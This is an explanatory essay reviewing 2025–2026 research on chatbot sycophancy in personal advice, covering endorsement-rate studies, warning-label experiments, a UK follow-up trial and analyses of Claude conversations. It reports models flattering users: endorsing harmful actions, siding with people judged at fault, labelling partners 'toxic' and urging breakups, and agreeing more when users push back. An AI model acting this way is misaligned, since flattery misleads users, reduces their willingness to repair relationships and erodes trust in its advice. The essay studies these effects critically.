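An AI system can seem to share users' values by agreeing with everything they say. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. On factual questions, they can measure it by checking whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Sycophancy is harder to measure in personal advice, because there may be no correct answer to abandon, and because a chatbot can flatter users while contradicting them. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it shows approval of the user by disagreeing.

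Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore measured how often chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta three sets of messages, and had another language model classify the replies:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was on average 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%.
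- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and where the community had decided that they had, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The article's headline figure is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be the average of these three numbers. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, and the relative difference on general advice is much larger than 49%.

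The Reddit comparison treats the majority verdict as the correct answer, which is problematic for questions of value. It is still informative because the voters, like the models, had only the poster's side of the story, yet they found fault with the poster. The models tested included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, both from 2024, so current chatbots may do better or worse.

A high endorsement rate doesn't prove flattery, since a chatbot could agree with a user for good reasons. *BASIL* (2025) proposes two measures of sycophancy that don't need a correct answer. They compare how much a model's stated beliefs change after it learns the user's opinion with how much a rational reasoner's beliefs would change. Some change is appropriate because a user's opinion can be evidence, for example about how a friend usually reacts to criticism.

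### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is evidence only if the advisor would have been less likely to agree had the user been wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agrees if user is right) / P(agrees if user is wrong)

"Right" has to refer to some fact here. On a moral question, that fact could be whether most outsiders would side with the user, or whether the user would keep the same view after hearing from the other person.

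Suppose someone who has quarreled with a friend thinks there is a 60% chance that most outsiders would side with them, which is odds of 1.5. An honest advisor correctly judges what most outsiders would think 80% of the time. Its agreement is therefore four times as likely if outsiders would side with the person as if they wouldn't (0.8/0.2). If it agrees, the odds rise to 6 and the probability to 86%. An advisor that agrees with everyone is equally likely to agree in either case, so the probability stays at 60%.

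A third advisor flatters the user half the time, at random, and gives its honest opinion the other half. It agrees with 90% of users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, a ratio of only 1.5.

| Advisor | Probability after it agrees | Probability after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 86% | 27% |
| Flatters half the time | 69% | 27% |
| Always agrees | 60% | It never disagrees |

Disagreement from an advisor that sometimes flatters is as informative as disagreement from an honest one, because the flatterer disagrees only when it is being honest. A user who knows that a chatbot tends to flatter should therefore discount its praise but not its criticism.

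The Reddit result puts a rough limit on how strongly a chatbot's approval can indicate that a poster has the community's support. The models sided with 51% of posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. Even if they sided with every poster whom the community supported, they would be only about twice as likely (1/0.51) to approve of a supported poster as of one judged wrong. Approval could then raise a 50% chance of having the community's support to 66% at most.

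An advisor whose verdict is worthless may still mention a useful fact, such as a company rule the user didn't know about. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational user if the chatbot selects it to fit what the user already believes. In the paper's model, a user draws a hypothesis *h\** from their current beliefs and shares it with the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h\** and returns an example from the real world, while a sycophantic one returns an example that would be likely if *h\** were true. The user can't tell the difference and updates their beliefs as if the example were unbiased.

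Averaged over the hypotheses users might share and the examples they might get back, the result is

average belief in *h* after the reply = belief in *h* before it

So such users each become more confident, but as a group they get no closer to the truth. Suppose 100 people have each canceled plans with a friend, and 60 think it was fine while 40 think it wasn't. Each tells a chatbot their view and gets examples that support it. Afterward the split is still about 60 to 40, but everyone is more confident.

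To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% |
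| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to be agreeable, with no instructions on sequences | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary behavior | 5.9% |

Random sequences, which ignored people's guesses, helped more than sequences chosen to contradict them. One likely reason is that a contradiction still depends on the guess. The sequence 2, 8, 14 refutes "increases by 2" but suggests another wrong rule, that the steps must be equal. A chatbot that always argues with the user may therefore be a worse advisor than one that doesn't know what the user thinks. But this task had a correct answer, and it is less obvious what would correspond to a random sequence when someone wants advice about a quarrel with a friend.

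### Conflicts discussed with a flattering chatbot

One-sided advice shifts people's judgments of moral dilemmas, so flattery may well affect how they see their own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a conflict, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much approval changed their answers on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval.

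| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a "human" or "AI" reply (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation, or changing one's behavior. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

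Participants also rated the flattering advisor's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", although it only took their side. A company that trains its chatbot to win users' approval could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

These effects are large for one short exchange, but they are differences between approving and disapproving replies. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often read such replies as approval.

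In the third experiment, too, there was no way to tell who had been at fault. Someone whose friend never repaid a loan may owe no apology, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologize would have raised their willingness to repair the relationship without giving better advice. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots can sway people in either direction. Flattery plausibly made people's judgments worse, because the chatbot took their side whatever they told it, but the ratings alone don't prove it.

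### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people dealt with conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those who had the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had the neutral one. This suggests that flattery has weaker effects when the alternative is neutrality rather than criticism. It isn't a failed replication of Cheng and colleagues' results, because a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other side more.

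A three-week trial with 1,364 people supports the same conclusion. Participants in three of its four groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, depending on the group. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one.

Flattery did have other effects. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although it spent about as much time with other people. It also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family, rather than the chatbot, for personal advice. Both differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending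 a friendship.

In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, without labels, on a problem of their own. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

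This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that people prefer an advisor who opposes their decision, but the findings are compatible if participants in that study were really choosing the recommendation they agreed with. The studies also differed in what was at stake, because criticism of one's own behavior hurts, while a person loses nothing by rejecting an opinion about a stranger's birthday dilemma.

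### Warnings, rewording and other remedies

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to reduce the effect of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgments just as much. In the first experiment, making the reply sound less warm and human didn't reduce the effect either.

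Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested stronger warnings. All 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

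The mildest label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their interest in using it again, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

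That conclusion is a little too strong. The third label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and feelings of being in the right by a similar 0.09, which wasn't. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For feelings of being in the right, the data could not rule out improvements as large as 0.19 with the second label and 0.20 with the third. Even so, a warning would solve only a small part of the problem. The confidence interval in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment implies that approval and disapproval left people about 0.6 standard deviations apart.

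People can recognize flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots much higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). But people who recognize flattery may still not resist it, and the choice experiment suggests that offering a less flattering style won't help users who prefer to be flattered.

Another approach is to hide which party is the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the closest test of this, compared prompts that presented a view as the user's own ("I") with prompts that attributed it to someone else ("they"). All seven models were more sycophantic when the view was presented as the user's own, by 13.6% on average. Someone who describes a quarrel between two colleagues without revealing that they are involved may therefore get a more independent opinion. However, the test did not measure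 how the answers affected users, and a one-sided account can reveal which party wrote it even without the word "I".

Users could also ask the chatbot for the other person's view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often than critical replies did, so a direct request might restore some of what is missing. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest chatbots that offer several perspectives or ask questions before giving an opinion. None of these experiments tested whether users who ask for the other person's view change their minds or become more willing to apologize.

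Users can also test whether a chatbot's agreement is informative. In the expense claims case, the person could say in one conversation that they are inclined to report the friend, and in a new one that they are inclined to keep quiet. If the chatbot approves both times, its approval doesn't help them decide. If it gives the same advice both times, it at least isn't echoing the user, though it may still be wrong. The test works only if the facts stay the same in both versions and the chatbot doesn't remember the first conversation.

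## Personal advice and what follows from taking it

Most experiments on moral advice and flattery end when participants answer the last question, so they can't show whether people later act on the advice or how it turns out for them. In one trial, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed up with people two to three weeks after they had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Other evidence comes from surveys and records of real conversations.

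### How many people ask for personal advice

In April 2026, 25% of Americans had asked AI for advice on a personal matter, another 19% would consider it and 50% wouldn't, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026). Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that perhaps half of chatbot users have asked for personal advice, though the two surveys worded their questions differently.

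Personal advice makes up a much smaller share of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) ran a classifier over about 639,000 conversations, each with a different user. In about 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. This is compatible with the survey, because someone who asks about a breakup once may ask for help with work every day.

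Some people ask AI about major decisions. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. Not all of them ask for advice, since the group includes people who use AI for amusement or companionship. 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 31%, or about 8% of all adult internet users, had used it to explore major family issues, such as whether to have children or where to live.

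These figures don't show how much the advice matters. In Anthropic's data, 22% of people mentioned having also looked for support elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Anthropic notes that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

### The AI Security Institute trial

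*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 UK adults. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they felt undervalued at work or had difficulty making friends. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem. Their chatbots differed in three ways, in every combination:

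- **Safety:** some had only a brief instruction to keep the user safe, and others had a long list of good practices, such as referring users to an expert when necessary.
- **Type of advice:** some had instructions to suggest specific actions, and others could give any kind of advice.
- **Personal information:** some could see the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers, and others couldn't.

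The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest instead. For all nine groups, a separate AI model checked GPT-4o's replies and had GPT-4o replace any that seemed harmful. Reviewers later judged that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

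| Group | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby conversation | 59.5% |
| Personal advice, all eight groups | 75.6% |
| Personal advice without personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal advice with personal information | 77.7% |

The gap between personal advice and hobby suggestions was 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Access to personal information added about 4 points (0.2 to 8). The safety instructions and the type of advice made no reliable difference.

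### High-stakes advice

Luettgau and colleagues also had an LLM rate the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to carry out. They found no reliable relationship between these stakes and whether participants followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high or very high, over 60% of participants reported following it. People with very severe problems were the least likely to report following the advice, but 62% still did.

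Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people misjudge the limits of AI competence, and argue that developers should provide safeguards instead of relying on users' caution. They may be right, but high stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully, which doesn't necessarily mean following it less. Someone with alarming symptoms who takes a chatbot's advice to see a doctor hasn't relied too much on the chatbot. The trial doesn't show how carefully participants thought about the advice before they acted.

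It is also unclear how much participants did to follow the advice. Few people can change careers in three weeks, so someone advised to do it might have said they followed the advice after only updating their CV.

### Effects on well-being

The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items, covering mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and work, into a single well-being score. They measured how much this score had changed since before the conversation. The table shows the differences between groups, with 95% intervals in brackets.

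| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice minus hobby conversation | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal information minus hobby conversation | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Researchers normally scale such scores so that 1 is about one standard deviation, which would make all these differences small. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had personal information also scored 0.05 higher (0.01 to 0.08) than people whose chatbot had none, but no higher than people who had talked about a hobby.

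Talking about a hobby briefly raised well-being, so the early difference of −0.09 between the groups doesn't mean that people who spent 20 minutes discussing their debts or their marriage felt worse than before they asked for advice. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups had returned roughly to where it started. Around 6% to 8% of each group showed a clinically meaningful increase in symptoms of depression or anxiety.

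Participants who followed the advice gained more well-being than those who didn't. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.11 in the advice groups and 0.17 in the hobby group. At least part of this difference must have a cause other than following the advice, because the people who later followed it were already ahead right after the conversation, by 0.05 and 0.13 respectively, before they had had time to act. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may have been more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

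### How much of the following was influence

The 75.6% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants didn't say beforehand what they planned to do, and some might have done the same thing without the advice. Participants followed surprising advice more often, which is some evidence that not all of them were doing what they had already planned. The figure also relies on self-reports, and people may misremember what they did or prefer to say that they took the advice.

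The chatbot also made suggestions when talking about hobbies, about 0.4 per exchange, so the hobby group isn't a baseline without advice. The 16-point gap is the difference in how often people followed two kinds of suggestion, not the effect of giving advice. People may have followed fewer hobby suggestions because they received fewer, or because a new recipe can wait longer than a problem with a manager.

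Randomly assigning whether the AI had access to personal information gives cleaner evidence, since the groups differed in nothing else. Access seems to have made the advice easier to act on, and the effect might be larger for a commercial chatbot that can draw on hundreds of past conversations. But a chatbot that has more information about someone may also be better at suggesting what they would have done anyway.

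Luettgau and colleagues find the high rate surprising because people in earlier experiments gave advice too little weight, especially advice from algorithms. The comparison is loose, because someone with a weight of advice of only 0.33 might well answer "yes" if asked whether they followed the advice. The trial also can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend or a counselor, since no group got advice from a person.

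It also covered only one conversation, with a 2024 model that had an extra safety filter. People who consult a chatbot about every argument with their partner may come to rely on it differently.

### Whether following advice without a benefit is a mistake

The trial is good evidence against a large average gain in well-being from personal advice compared with talking about a hobby such as gardening, since the interval at the follow-up extends only to 0.04 above the hobby group. But there are several reasons not to conclude that participants relied on the chatbot inappropriately.

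Under the definition that Ibrahim and colleagues propose, reliance is appropriate if the user gets the outcome they wanted, and participants may have wanted something other than a higher score on a 90-item questionnaire. If someone asks how to stop arguing with their sister, the obvious check is whether they still argue. Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made participants feel better and found no difference from the hobby group, but this question was still about feelings, not about whether the problem had been resolved.

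Three weeks may also be too short to show whether advice helped. Leaving a bad job can make the first month harder and the next five years better, or the reverse.

What people give up to follow the advice also matters. Someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice and feels no different has lost far more than someone who takes a daily walk with the same result. An average across both kinds of advice is therefore a poor measure of either.

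The most useful comparison would be between people who follow a piece of advice and similar people who get the same advice but don't. Experimenters can't force anyone to follow advice, but they could send reminders to a random half of the participants. If the reminders led more people to follow the advice and also improved their lives, that would be much better evidence that it was worth following.

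### Handing over decisions in real conversations

Participants in the trial asked for advice because researchers had invited them to, whereas the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied show what people do on their own. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or hand over actions that should express their own values. The table summarizes the ratings for the last two risks.

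| Rating | Moral judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user asks about small decisions, such as whether to send a message now |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

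Severe cases of each of the three risks were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. False beliefs were the most common, at 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily.

Users who handed over moral judgments typically asked questions like "am I wrong" or "does he love me". Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave. Users rarely objected. They handed over actions most often in personal relationships, followed by careers and money.

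Objecting to an AI's personal advice may not have helped users much. Anthropic's study of personal guidance from its model Claude found sycophantic replies in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Replies were sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships. In later tests of relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

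A severe rating doesn't mean that the user came to harm. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with doctors, who have great power over their patients' choices but usually use it in the patients' interest. The ratings are also approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always returned "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

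Users may be handing over more decisions than they used to. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward more personal topics can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models changed, users became more open, or different people started giving feedback.

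### Regret

Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a potential for harm, but substantially less to those with signs that they had actually acted against their own values. The lower approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because these signs often included expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to praise it.

Measuring regret also leaves out people who never discover that they were misled. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, compared with 0.018% for signs that users had acted against their values. Some of the users with false beliefs ended relationships or lost money, but most kept their beliefs, and they rated the conversations above average.

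The 0.018% figure is a share of all conversations, and about 40% of those were about software development. The share among people who sent a message that a chatbot wrote must be higher, so the figure doesn't measure how likely someone is to regret sending one.

There is also no comparison with the regret people feel about messages they wrote themselves or advice they took from friends. Users who wrote "it wasn't me" complained more specifically that the message didn't sound like them, but they often did so after the other person had rejected or blocked them. Someone whose AI-written message led to a second date had less reason to complain, even if the message sounded no more like them.

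Advice to act probably produces more visible regret than advice to wait. A user who sends an angry message on Claude's advice soon sees the result, while a user whom Claude persuades not to declare their love may never learn how the other person would have responded.

Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance, which would at least include people who don't return to complain. Researchers could also run an experiment in which some people write a difficult message themselves and others send a chatbot's draft, then ask both groups a month later whether they would send it again.
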